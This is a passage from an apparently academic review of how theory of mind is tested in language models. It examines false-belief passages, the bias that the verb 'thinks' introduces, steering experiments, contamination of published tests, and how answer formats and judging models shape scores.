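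But the study is only a partial defence of the models. If GPT-4's errors came only from the poor grasp of the physical world that *Understanding Large Language Models* describes, telling it that anyone could see inside should have helped. Instead, GPT-4 needed to be told that a person who looks at something in plain view comes to know what it is. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that this inference is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind, so it is hard to dismiss as an auxiliary demand. A story that says Anna recognises the ice cream gives the model much of the inference that the test was supposed to measure.

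GPT-4's failures are therefore good evidence that it did not reliably work out what people learn by looking, but weak evidence that it could not represent a belief at all. Shapira and colleagues say that a model which fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. But many of the 757 people who took Strachan's altered tests also failed at least one task, so by that standard they wouldn't have theory of mind either.

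### When a later model passes

Newer models sometimes pass where older ones failed. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 assigned a probability of almost 100% to the container that matched the character's belief in every version of the story. GPT-4o assigned it an average of 43% in one version and about 77% in others. GPT-5 may have been better at reasoning about beliefs, but it may also have been trained on more stories of this type.

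Hu and colleagues call one form of such practice "training away". Researchers publish a failure or send the altered stories to a company's online model. The company then uses this material to update the model, which learns to answer those stories without changing how it handles beliefs in general. Writing new stories helps only temporarily, because the company may receive each one as soon as a tester uses it. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing openly available models that stay fixed.

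Ullman chose not to supply a program for generating alterations because he foresaw that developers could train a model on its output until it passed, which would not show what the model had learned. He apologised in a footnote for probably having made future researchers' work harder by publishing his examples.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model's failures have been trained away. Shapira and colleagues tried to detect something similar by comparing each model's scores, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on public and secret questions from the same test of social reasoning. They found no significant difference, but this didn't rule out training on similar material.

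In ExploreToM, Sclar and colleagues tested such training on a small model, Llama-3.1 8B, using 79,700 questions and answers about stories from their program. The model's score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, an older false-belief test, and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, which asks about beliefs about beliefs. The model also coped with stories that had more people and events than any it had trained on, so it had learned more than a list of answers. But on FANToM, which tests beliefs in long conversations, its score stayed close to zero (0.3% before and 0.2% after), possibly because the training stories were much shorter. The ToMi scores alone would not have shown how far the improvement extended.

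The uneven results from de Haan and colleagues are a small reason to doubt that training on similar stories explains all the recent progress. Ullman published his alterations together, so a model that had simply learned from his paper should have improved on transparent containers as well as on labels. But a company may have trained its models on other stories about misleading labels. A pass would be more convincing if the model were fixed and its training data were public and contained no alterations of the kind being tested.

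## Whether choices follow the character's knowledge or the wording

Altering a story to change what a character can know often also changes the story's length, wording or plausibility. Trott and colleagues control these better in their 192 passages, which include the story of Sean's book. The passages repeat the same stories with small variations, so a tester can measure how much each variation changes a model's choice.

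### Twelve scenarios in sixteen versions

There are 12 scenarios, each with its own characters, object and pair of places. Trott and colleagues varied four details with two settings each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of every scenario:

- Sean watches Anna move the book, or he is out of the room when she does it.
- The last sentence begins "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the".
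- The first place named is the box, where the book starts, or the basket, where it ends up.
- The last place named is the box or the basket.

Small edits change the order in which the places are mentioned. For instance, Anna moves the book "from the box to the basket" or "to the basket from the box". Every passage names each place exactly twice.

Any rule that ignores whether Sean saw the move, such as "choose the first place named" or "choose the old place after 'thinks' and the new place after 'goes'", gets exactly 96 of the 192 passages right, even if it combines the verb with both kinds of order. This is because each passage in which he saw the move is paired with one in which he didn't, and the two have the same verb and the same order. The rule gives the same answer to both, and that answer is right for only one of them.

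This balance also gives the overall score a simple meaning. If F is the share of false-belief passages after which a model names the old place, and T is the share of true-belief passages after which it does so, then

accuracy = 1/2 + (F − T)/2

GPT-3's score of 74.5% means it named the old place 49 percentage points more often when the character had missed the move. A general preference for the old place would make GPT-3 name it more often whether or not the character had missed the move, so it adds nothing to the score. GPT-3 did have such preferences. For example, naming the old place first almost quadrupled its odds of choosing it.

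The design cannot balance the words that reveal whether Sean saw the move. In the published examples, the character "watches" in the true-belief version and is away in the false-belief version. A model could get passages like these right by choosing the new place whenever "watches" appears and the old place otherwise, which is close to the rule Perner wrote out. A high score therefore shows that a model uses more than verbs and word order, but not that it represents a belief.

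The human score of 82.7% depends on which participants are included. Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online. Each read one passage, typed the missing word, and then answered two questions about where the object had been at the start and at the end. The researchers excluded 513 people who got either question wrong, and 613 remained after all exclusions. When they put excluded participants back and dropped only answers that named neither place, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's.

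Three-quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place, so many of the people who gave them had probably not read the passage properly. Excluding these people makes sense if the aim is to measure what attentive people can do. But GPT-3 also failed at least one check question on 14% of passages, and its score includes those passages. This difference makes the human lead of eight points less certain.

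### Forty-one open models

In February 2026, Trott and colleagues used the passages again to test 41 models whose weights anyone can download. The models came from five families (Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5) and had at most 32 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. For each model, the researchers tested whether knowing if the character saw the move helped predict the model's log odds, after controlling for the verb and the order of places.

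It did for 14 of the 41 (34%), always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, which by the formula above is a shift of only 13 percentage points between the two kinds of story. Versions of OLMo 2 13B, a model by the Allen Institute for AI, scored highest, at 74.5%.

The 34% reflects the sample more than language models in general, because the sample included models as small as Pythia 14M, which has 14 million parameters. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, though OLMo 2 13B was more accurate than OLMo 2 32B. Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models through a hosting service. All seven were sensitive to the character's knowledge, with accuracy from 57.8% to 73.4%.

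Asking a question made little difference. The 21 models trained to follow instructions averaged 62% when asked where the character thought the object was, and 59.4% when they completed the sentence. The best models did no better when asked the question.

### The distributional baseline

Trott and colleagues were also interested in people. Children hear a great deal of talk about what others think and want, and one theory holds that this helps them learn to reason about beliefs. A language model offers a way to estimate how much a learner could get from language alone. If the statistics of language fully explain people's answers, a model that has learned those statistics should predict the answers, and it should not help to know whether Sean saw the move. The test of this idea, the distributional baseline, has five steps:

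1. Record the model's log odds for every passage.
2. Collect people's answers to the same passages.
3. Fit an equation that predicts people's answers from the log odds, the verb and the order of places.
4. Fit it again with an extra term for whether the character saw the move.
5. Check whether the extra term improves the predictions by more than chance would.

Leaving out the terms for verb and order, the second equation is

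log odds that a person names the old place = a + b × M + c × K

M is the model's log odds, and K is 1 for a false belief and 0 for a true one. Suppose a model gives log odds of +0.5 to both a false-belief passage and its true-belief partner. Without K, the equation predicts that people will name the old place equally often after both. If 85% of people name it after the false-belief passage and 20% after the true-belief one, the equation needs K to fit both rates.

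Adding the character's knowledge (K) to the statistical model improved its fit for GPT-3 by 30.4, where anything above 3.84 is statistically significant. K also improved the fit for all 41 open models and for the seven larger ones. The best language model's log odds accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers across passages.

So these models learned enough from text to respond to a character's knowledge, but not enough to match the human response. Trott and colleagues suggest that people may also draw on social experience, contact with the physical world or innate abilities.

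However, a model's log odds are an imperfect measure of the information in language statistics, because each model adds its own errors, such as GPT-3's preference for the place named first. Even if language statistics fully explained people's answers, an imperfect measure of them would leave some variation for K to explain. The result therefore rules out the claim that these models capture everything people do, but it is weaker evidence that no learner could learn to do so from text. Even a model that made K unnecessary would only match people's behaviour, and might not compute its answers the way people do.

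### Six tests of GPT-3

Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) had already used the same method more broadly in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*. They gave GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) and people six tests, together called EPITOME. The sixth test has two versions.

| Test | What the respondent does | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Completes the 192 passages | 74% | 83% |
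| Recursive mindreading | Picks the scene that fits who knows what about whom | 73% | 84% |
| Short story | Explains the characters' feelings in a Hemingway story | 62% | 46% |
| Strange stories | Explains why someone said something they didn't mean literally | 83% | 86% |
| Indirect requests | Decides whether a remark is a request | 50% | 63% |
| Scalar implicature, "some" | Bets on how many of three objects have a feature | 25% | 59% |
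| Scalar implicature, exact number | The same, after hearing a number | 45% | 73% |

In the test of indirect requests, a character such as Jonathan says that it is cold when the heater is broken. If he doesn't know it is broken, he may be asking someone to turn it on. If he does know, he is probably just complaining. GPT-3 treated every remark as a request, so it was right half the time.

People called the remark a request less often when the speaker knew about the obstacle, while GPT-3's log odds did not reliably change. A tester who compared only the scores might have missed this and concluded that GPT-3 performed as well as people, because the gap between 50% and 63% was not statistically significant. This is a good reason to measure how answers change with a character's knowledge as well as how many are correct.

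The scalar implicature test also depends on what a speaker knows. A speaker who says that some of three pizzas have cheese in the crust implies that not all of them do if the speaker has looked at all three, but not if the speaker has looked at only two. GPT-3 often failed to draw this inference when the speaker had seen all three. People also did poorly with "some", perhaps because the word could refer to the pizzas the speaker had seen or to all three.

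Four of the tests varied what a character or speaker knew or believed: false belief, recursive mindreading, indirect requests and scalar implicature. In all four, what the character or speaker knew or believed still helped to predict people's answers after Jones and colleagues had accounted for GPT-3's answers. GPT-3's shortfall on false-belief stories was therefore not limited to those 12 scenarios, though all of these results come from one model of the GPT-3 generation.

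### The effect of "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the 192 passages to 17 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, from six families. Larger models did better on false-belief passages but worse on true-belief ones. This is surprising, because a reader can answer a true-belief passage by naming the book's real location, without considering Sean's beliefs.

The verb in the last sentence explains much of the pattern. Models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones when the verb was "thinks", and the reverse when it was an action verb. The table gives the accuracy of four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Each figure comes from 48 passages.

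| Parameters | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, action verb | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, action verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 75% | 77% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 4% | 69% | 100% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 54% | 19% | 90% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 83% | 35% | 75% |

After "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model named the old place in 94% of false-belief passages and 81% of true-belief ones, so whether the character saw the move changed its answer only slightly. A tester who used only false-belief stories with "thinks" would have judged the model nearly perfect.

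In the table, the 32-billion-parameter model's answers depended more on what the character knew, and less on the verb, than the 13-billion-parameter model's did. In the smaller model, having the character miss the move raised the share of old-place answers by 28 percentage points on average, while using "thinks" raised it by 55. In the larger model, the increases were 46 and 27 points.

Its true-belief scores were still low because it favoured the old place overall, choosing it 68% of the time, compared with 26% for the smallest model. "Scaling harms true-belief performance" accurately describes the scores, but it doesn't mean that larger models' choices depended less on what the character saw.

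Across the model families, further training to follow instructions weakened the verb's influence, while further training to reason strengthened it. The second result may be weak evidence of how reasoning models behave in use, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two words immediately after the passage, which gave these models no chance to reason before answering.

### Why a verb should matter

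Both teams attribute the bias to how people use the verb. A speaker who says "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" accepts that Bo went. The verb "thinks" is non-factive, meaning that "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" leaves open whether the belief is true. But a speaker who was sure that Bo had gone would usually choose "knows", so "thinks" also hints that Alex may be wrong. Linguists call this hint an anti-presupposition.

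If writers mostly use "thinks" where a belief is doubtful or false, a model can learn the association from text. It will then favor completing "Sean thinks the book is in the" with a place where the book isn't. That is a mistake when Sean has just watched Anna move the book, but it is a reasonable prediction about how people write, because few writers would mention that Sean thinks the book is in the basket if everyone, including Sean, knows that it is.

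The wording of the action sentence probably affects the choice on its own. A person can get a book only from where it is, so a reader who takes "Sean goes to get the book from the" to describe what Sean succeeds in doing is likely to complete it with the real location. This would help explain why the 7-billion-parameter model got only 4% of false-belief passages right with an action verb, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

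People show the same bias. Trott and colleagues reanalyzed the human answers and found that "thinks" multiplied people's odds of naming the old place by about 2.8, a larger effect than in about 49% of the 41 models. But the character's knowledge affected people more than it affected any model. Language statistics could therefore explain why the verb influences people, but the statistics these models learned don't fully explain the influence of knowledge.

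The choice of verb also affects models' answers in tests without stories. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) reports a test in which a user states a belief, such as "I believe that X", and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. The test covered ten models, 1,000 claims and 18 expressions, including "suppose", "was told" and "seriously doubt". Average accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones with some expressions, and 14 points lower with others.

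### Finding the bias inside a model

The makers of OLMo 2 published its training data and copies of the model saved at many points in training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the data for the 192 passages and found none, so the model can't have memorised the answers. The data probably included many other stories like the Sally and Anne one.

The saved copies show that OLMo 2 became good at grammar early in pre-training but did better than chance on false-belief passages only much later. The gap between its scores on false and true beliefs then widened as pre-training continued. The influence of "thinks" therefore came from learning to predict text, before any training as a helpful assistant.

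To test whether something inside the model caused the bias, the researchers used a method called steering on OLMo 2 7B Instruct. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text up to that point as a long list of numbers. The researchers took pairs of passages that differed only in whether the last sentence had "thinks" or an action verb, and subtracted one passage's list from the other's. They called the difference a "think" vector, which they could add to or subtract from the model's numbers while it processed a passage. For each scenario, they built the vector from the other 11 scenarios, so it contained no information about the story being tested.

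Steering worked best in layers 10 to 12. In false-belief passages with an action verb, adding the vector raised the model's accuracy and subtracting it lowered accuracy. In true-belief passages with an action verb, the effects were reversed. Subtracting the vector also raised accuracy in true-belief passages that already had "thinks". The vector thus changed the model's choices much as the wording did, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation between verbs and scores.

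It is less certain that the vector represents "thinks" in particular. The paired sentences also differ in whether they use "in the" or "from the" and whether they describe a thought or an errand, so the vector could represent any of these differences. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only two kinds of verb and did not check whether steering disturbs the model's answers to factual questions. Sahin and colleagues report that a related signal in another model tracks mismatches with reality even when nobody's belief is involved.

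### Asking about the person who moved the object

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) found a more damaging weakness in OLMo 2 13B. In one of the 12 scenarios, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. The researchers changed the last sentence to ask about Marta, who always knows where the wine is because she put it there.

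Given "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model tended to choose the garage. It was more likely to do so when David had missed the move, although his ignorance does not affect what Marta believes. A model that tracked each character's knowledge separately should not make this mistake.

Rivière and colleagues then asked the model about plain facts. It could usually name the object's starting place, its final place and the person who moved it. But when asked who had first put the object away, it tended to name the person who moved it later. This error is hard to reconcile with an accurate understanding of the scene, since the difference between David's knowledge and Marta's depends on who did what. The result held when the researchers used the same verb in both questions about people, so the choice of "put" or "moved" doesn't explain it.

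### Cues and beliefs together

These experiments are strong evidence of cue integration, because a single verb can reverse a model's answer when the character's knowledge stays the same. Researchers applied the linguistic account only after they had seen the errors, so the errors don't confirm it. But it fits the later findings that people have the same bias and that steering mostly moved OLMo 2's answers in the expected directions. The account comes close to the kind of specific, testable explanation that Heyes asked sceptics to provide.

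Kouwenhoven and colleagues write that the crossover "does not necessarily imply an absence of genuine ToM reasoning", because learned patterns could help or hinder such reasoning without replacing it. The results for OLMo 2 32B are consistent with such reasoning, since the character's knowledge affected its choices more than the verb did. They are also consistent with a model that combines one cue from "thinks" with another from "watches". The 192 passages cannot separate these explanations, because the model has to infer what the character saw from a few key words.

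Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose attributing theory of mind to a model only if it does equally well on false and true beliefs. This would correctly rule out the 13-billion-parameter model, but it seems too strict in general, because adults also find the true-belief passages somewhat harder and the word "thinks" affects their answers too. A fairer standard would require a character's knowledge to influence a model's answers at least as much as it influences people's, whatever the verb.

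No model in these studies met that requirement, but all were open-weight models or GPT-3, well below the current frontier. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), frontier models got every item right, while models with only pre-training failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters. The items asked what one character thinks another falsely believes, and random ordering prevented models from passing by repeating the most recent answer. GPT-5 was also close to perfect in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, where knowing an object's real location skewed the judgements of human adults but not GPT-5's.

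In both of those tests the right answer matched the character's false belief, so a bias from "thinks" could only have helped. Passages in which Sean watches the move and the last sentence has "thinks" would be a more informative test of a frontier model. Claude and GPT-5 did get every altered story right when somebody told the character about the move, which they could not have done by habitually naming the old place.

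## How answer options change what is measured

Trott and colleagues scored only a model's preference between two places, not anything else it might have said about Sean's book. Fixed answers make a test easier to mark, but they can also give the respondent information that isn't in the story.

### Why testers use options

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue for multiple choice in *ToMBench* on practical grounds. Psychologists often test theory of mind with open questions that experts mark by hand. This works for a small group of children, but *ToMBench* had 2,860 questions and ten models to test. Marking by hand would have been expensive, and two markers might have scored the same answer differently. A program can mark multiple-choice answers, and anyone who repeats the marking gets the same result.

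Options also make scores easier to interpret. Someone who guesses among four options gets about 25% right, so 30% is a poor result. Options make it simple to compare models with people, too. On ToMBench, graduate students scored 85.4% and the best version of GPT-4 scored 75.3%.

### What the options add

In one ToMBench item, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him. Mike feels guilty rather than proud, and the respondent has to say why:

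- He dislikes the piano, and his brother forced him to learn it.
- He made a serious mistake and worries that others will find out.
- He worries that the prize money won't pay for a new piano.
- His brother works very hard, with no free time, to pay for his lessons.

The last answer is the best one. But the story doesn't mention lessons or what they cost the brother, so the option supplies the fact that explains the guilt. Without the list, a respondent could reasonably suggest that Mike had cheated or beaten a friend. The list cuts the possible explanations to four and states each one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a long-standing criticism that such questions test whether someone can rank or check answers rather than produce one.

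A respondent may also be able to pick the right option without the story. Testers can check this by removing the story, as Hu and colleagues did with their pragmatic items. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reports a similar check on questions about videos. Models that couldn't see the video kept about half of their accuracy. After a correction for guessing, they kept 29% on average, with a range from 12% on one dataset to 45% on another. The figures may be quite different for stories about beliefs, but the range suggests that they depend a lot on how the test-writers chose the options.

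Zhong and colleagues looked for such clues in eight theory-of-mind datasets. They tested whether simple features, such as an option's length or the words it shared with the story, predicted the right option. They also had a language model propose shortcut rules and kept those that beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. Four of the eight datasets had at least one of these two kinds of shortcut.

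### Correcting for guessing

Testers often adjust a score for lucky guesses. Suppose a respondent knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random among n options on the rest. Then

score = k + (1 − k)/n

and so

k = (score − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

For a score of 70% with four options, k is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%. The respondent knew 60% of the answers and guessed a quarter of the other 40% correctly.

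The correction is accurate only if the model guesses at random among all four options, and models often don't. If a model can always rule out two options without understanding the story, it guesses between the other two, and the same 70% score means that it worked out only 40% of the answers. But if each question has a wrong option that the model always picks when it can't work out the answer, it gains nothing from guessing and must have worked out all 70%.

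The formula can give an impossible result. GPT-4o got 15.3% of the two-option questions right about whether Mary's decision to buy the mouldy chips was reasonable. The formula then estimates the share of questions it got right without guessing as −69%. GPT-4o's errors came from a consistent bias towards the wrong option, which correcting for lucky guesses cannot remove.

Models may also favour a particular letter or position. To address this, Chen and colleagues shuffled the options five times and counted the answer a model chose most often. They skipped this for GPT-4, whose answers hardly changed in a pilot. Shuffling makes a fixed preference for "A" much less useful, but taking the most common answer hides some inconsistency, because a model that is right in three of the five orders gets the same score as one that is right in all five.

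### Scoring the same model in different ways

Taking the options away usually lowers scores. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared multiple-choice and free-response answers on 850 pairs about the news from April 2026. Free response lowered accuracy by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for GPT-4o-mini, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Multiple choice may therefore be good enough for comparing models, but it is less suitable for deciding whether a model has an ability at all, because that depends on how high the score is.

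Options can also make a test harder. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the options from Hi-ToM, the test of beliefs about beliefs. Its answers are names of containers, which are easy to mark without a list.

| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 48.1% | 62.9% |
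| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 55.7% | 51.0% |

Gong and colleagues give an example in which a reasoning model searched for ways to justify one option or another when given the answer options, but worked through the events in order without them. They conclude that options lead reasoning models to match answers instead of deducing them.

A simpler explanation for some of the improvement may be a limit on output length. Gong and colleagues limited most models to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is very roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. If the limit applied to this model, some of its wrong answers may have been unfinished, and a shorter prompt with no answer options to compare may have helped it finish within the limit.

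Gong and colleagues also had models reason before seeing the options. This helped on Hi-ToM but not on ToMBench, where many questions have more than one sensible answer. One question is why Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang while they watch other children play. A model reasoned that the smile might mean they agreed to go to the park, which may have been a reasonable answer but wasn't among the four options. On such questions, the options partly determine what counts as right, so a respondent may fail only because it hasn't seen them.

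The result also depends on how the tester reads the model's choice. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports that when the task is to continue a text, models do significantly worse when they have to pick a letter than when the tester scores the continuations directly. Sean's story is a task of this kind, so turning it into a question with options A and B could lower a model's score. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) found that a model's apparent answers to pragmatic items depended on whether the testers used free responses, probabilities, ratings or similarity to the options.

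### One fact in six formats

Since each format has its own weaknesses, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANTOM*, asked about the same fact in several. In one of their 256 conversations, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The model then answers six kinds of question:

- What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? (A written answer.)
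- The same question, with two options.
- Who could correctly say what breed the dog is? (A list of names.)
- Could this person say what breed it is? (Yes or no, for each person.)
- Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? (A list of names.)
- Does this person know it? (Yes or no, for each person.)

Under the strictest score, a model gets credit for a set only if it answers all six kinds of question correctly. To compare models with people, Kim and colleagues left out the written answer but still required all the others to be right. By this measure, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, prompted to think step by step, got 26.6% of sets right, compared with 87.5% for people. Most models also did worse when they had to write what Kailey believed than when they chose between two options.

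Kim and colleagues call it "illusory" theory of mind when a model gets some of these questions right but fails others that need the same reasoning. The label seems fair when a model picks the right belief for Kailey but can't say who heard about the dog, because the right answer depends on what Kailey heard. But the all-or-nothing score exaggerates the problem. Even without the written answers, an average set has about a dozen questions, since the yes/no ones cover several people. A model with a 90% chance of getting each of 12 questions right would get all 12 right only 28% of the time (0.9 to the power of 12), if its errors were independent. The human participants had fewer chances to make a mistake, because they answered only three of the five kinds of question that counted.

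Training can raise even this strict score. Flan-T5 XL, a much smaller model, got 53.7% of sets right by the same standard after Kim and colleagues trained it on other conversations from the same test. Agreement between formats is therefore better evidence when a model has not been trained on those formats.

### When children have to find their own word

Changing the format can change what a test measures in people too. The children's version of the "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" test shows photographs of the area around a person's eyes and offers four words for each, such as "friendly", "surprised", "sad" and "worried". *Comparisons of an Open-Ended vs. Forced-Choice ‘Mind Reading’ Task* (Cassels and Birch, 2014) compared this version with one in which children said in their own words what the person was feeling.

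In the first study, 118 children aged 4 to 8 took the test either with answer options or without them. Scores averaged 49% with options and 29% without. Only scores on the open version were related to how empathetic the children said they were, and the correlation was fairly weak (0.29, compared with 0.09 for the version with options).

In the second study, 85 typically developing children took both versions, with different photographs in each. Their scores on the two were essentially unrelated (a correlation of −0.10). The version with options predicted verbal ability much better. It was also related to scores on the "strange stories" test, but this relation disappeared once Cassels and Birch accounted for verbal ability. A tester who saw only the original relation might have taken it as evidence that both tests measured theory of mind.

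The open version also better distinguished these children from 54 others with learning disorders and known social difficulties. The second group scored clearly lower on the open version but about the same on the version with options, perhaps because they were three years older and had similar verbal ability.

The lack of a correlation is less striking than it looks, because the full open version had low reliability and each child took only half of the items in each format, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Cassels and Birch also marked the open answers more generously, accepting any feeling of the right general kind (positive, negative, neutral or hostile), so "happy" counted when the intended word was "friendly". The two versions therefore differed in how finely they distinguished feelings as well as in whether they had options. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume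 that a model's score with options reveals much about how it would describe a person's feelings without them.

### Asking for an explanation

The strange stories, which Strachan and colleagues also used, have long had open-ended questions. For *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT an Italian version in early 2024. For each of 13 stories, the model had to say whether a character's statement was true and why the character had said it, and it earned a point only if both answers were right. GPT-3.5 scored 11 and GPT-4 scored 13, while typically developing people averaged 11.5 and autistic people 9.5.

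In one test item, Simon, a notorious liar, has hidden Max's racket and tells Max where to look. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that Simon's statement was false, but wrongly explained that Max might still look where Simon said, although Max knows that Simon lies. A test with only the yes/no question would have counted this as a success.

These scores come from a single run of each model, and the stories are based on a 1994 test that may be described in the models' training data. Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, tried to make the stories less helpful. In one, an army captures an enemy soldier and wants to know where his side's tanks are. He knows his captors expect him to lie, so he truthfully says the tanks are in the mountains. The model has to explain why he said this. Mentioning the double bluff earns 2 points, saying only that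 he wants to save the tanks earns 1, and saying he was scared earns 0.

Babarczy and colleagues tested five models and 30 students on 34 stories, some about people's mental states and others about animals or physical events. In one version of the stories, they removed phrases that gave strong hints, such as "he will certainly lie to them". In another, they added irrelevant facts, such as a prisoner's concussion.

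GPT-4o did about as well as the students, and neither removing hints nor adding irrelevant facts lowered its score significantly. GPT-3.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Phi 3 did worse overall. Removing hints lowered the last three models' scores more than it lowered the students'. Adding irrelevant facts lowered the students' scores too, and it didn't lower any model's score significantly more than theirs.

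GPT-4o had no answer options, so its result is hard to explain by guessing or elimination. But the result is weaker evidence about theory of mind specifically. Babarczy and colleagues measured the effect of removing hints across all the stories combined, so the smaller models may have had trouble with inference in general. The students and GPT-4o also scored at least 1.84 out of 2 on the mental-state stories, which leaves little room to detect a difference between them.

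### Asking for the beliefs themselves

An even more open approach is to have the model write down what everyone in a story believes. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) did this with 895 stories from ToMBench. In an example like Sean's story, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but also write that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob has no reason to believe this, since he doesn't know she moved it. Asking only where Bob will look would not reveal the mistake.

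Bawatneh and colleagues compared each model's list of beliefs with a reference list. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's beliefs that match the reference list with the share of reference beliefs that the model found. If both shares are 60%, F1 is also 60%.

| Model | Beliefs written out (F1) | ToMBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.6% | 80.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.0% | 54.0% |
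| Mistral Large | 53.5% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1% | 71.3% |

Gemma 3 was second-best at writing out beliefs but one of the worst at answering the questions. This difference in ranking suggests that the two tests measure partly different things. The gap between a single model's two scores is less informative because the two columns use different scales. Models were also better at listing plain facts from a story than at listing what a particular character believed.

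The reference lists are imperfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, after Bawatneh and colleagues compared several models with human annotators on 21 other stories. Claude's F1 against the human lists was only 72.9%. A model that scores 62% against Claude's lists may therefore be closer to the best achievable score than it seems, and some of its "errors" may be beliefs that a person would have accepted.

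### Marking free text

Somebody has to decide whether a written answer is right. Attanasio and colleagues had three researchers mark each of ChatGPT's answers and discuss disagreements until they agreed. Babarczy and colleagues had one person mark the answers, so nobody knows how often a second marker would have given a different score.

Large tests usually need a program to mark the responses. Kim and colleagues had a program measure whether each written response about Kailey was closer in meaning to "Kailey does not know the breed" or to "Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever". Nonsense, such as a name repeated many times, could be rated closer to the right answer, so they also required the response to share enough words with that answer. *TactfulToM* (2025), a test about white lies, also matched free responses to the closest option, using three methods. This marking brings back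 some of the limits of a fixed list of options, even though the model never sees the list.

Another language model can judge the answers more flexibly, but the scores then depend heavily on which model is the judge. In OmniToM, GPT-5 judged which beliefs matched. It agreed with people 88% of the time, compared with 76% for Llama 3.3. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama, every score they compared rose by 14 to 19 percentage points, although the ranking stayed much the same. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, changing the judge moved scores for the same answers by up to 14.7 points. Differences this large could decide whether a model appears to match people, so testers should use the same judge for the model's answers and people's answers, and check a sample of its decisions by hand.

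### What written answers cannot rule out

A respondent who has to write an answer can't guess from a short list, eliminate bad options or take an explanation from a good one, but can still use any cues in the story. Zhong and colleagues found that a single rule gives the right answer to 95% of Hi-ToM's questions. If the question is where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks an object is, the rule is to name the place where the object was when Nathan left. A model can follow this rule just as easily without options, so DeepSeek-R1's higher score in the open format doesn't show that it worked out anyone's beliefs.

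*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in Hi-ToM. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch a cake being moved and know that the others saw it too, then "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has the same answer as "Where is the cake?" Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 questions with four levels of belief depended on a different event for each level. The paper tested models on new stories in which every level did, and asked for written answers. Four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on questions about one person's belief and 20.0% on those with four levels.

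People also found the new questions hard. In a small pilot where they couldn't reread the stories, they got 6.7% of the four-level questions right, compared with 41.7% of similar questions that allowed a shortcut. The models' low scores are therefore weak evidence that they lack theory of mind, but they do suggest that high scores on earlier tests overstated how many levels of belief a model could follow. The new stories may still contain a cue. GPT-6 Sol did slightly better with five levels than with four, possibly because the answer to a five-level question tended to be one of the first places mentioned.

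Asking for an explanation along with the answer can expose some shortcuts. When Zhong and colleagues trained models on data with shortcuts, about 90% of the models' explanations were logically unsound, even though their answers to that kind of question were usually right. One explanation went from the fact that Jack had seen some beans go into a red envelope to the conclusion that Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks they are there, without addressing what Nathan or Emma knew.

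A sound explanation is harder to interpret, because models learn from text in which people explain why characters lie, hint and make mistakes. A model could reach its answer in some other way and then produce a good explanation, as GPT-4 did in the early work that Riemer and colleagues mention. A tester can check this by asking for a prediction that follows from the explanation, such as where Max will look if he believes Simon has started telling the truth. If the prediction is wrong, the model probably wasn't using the reasoning it gave.

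## Whether choosing the intended meaning requires reasoning about the speaker

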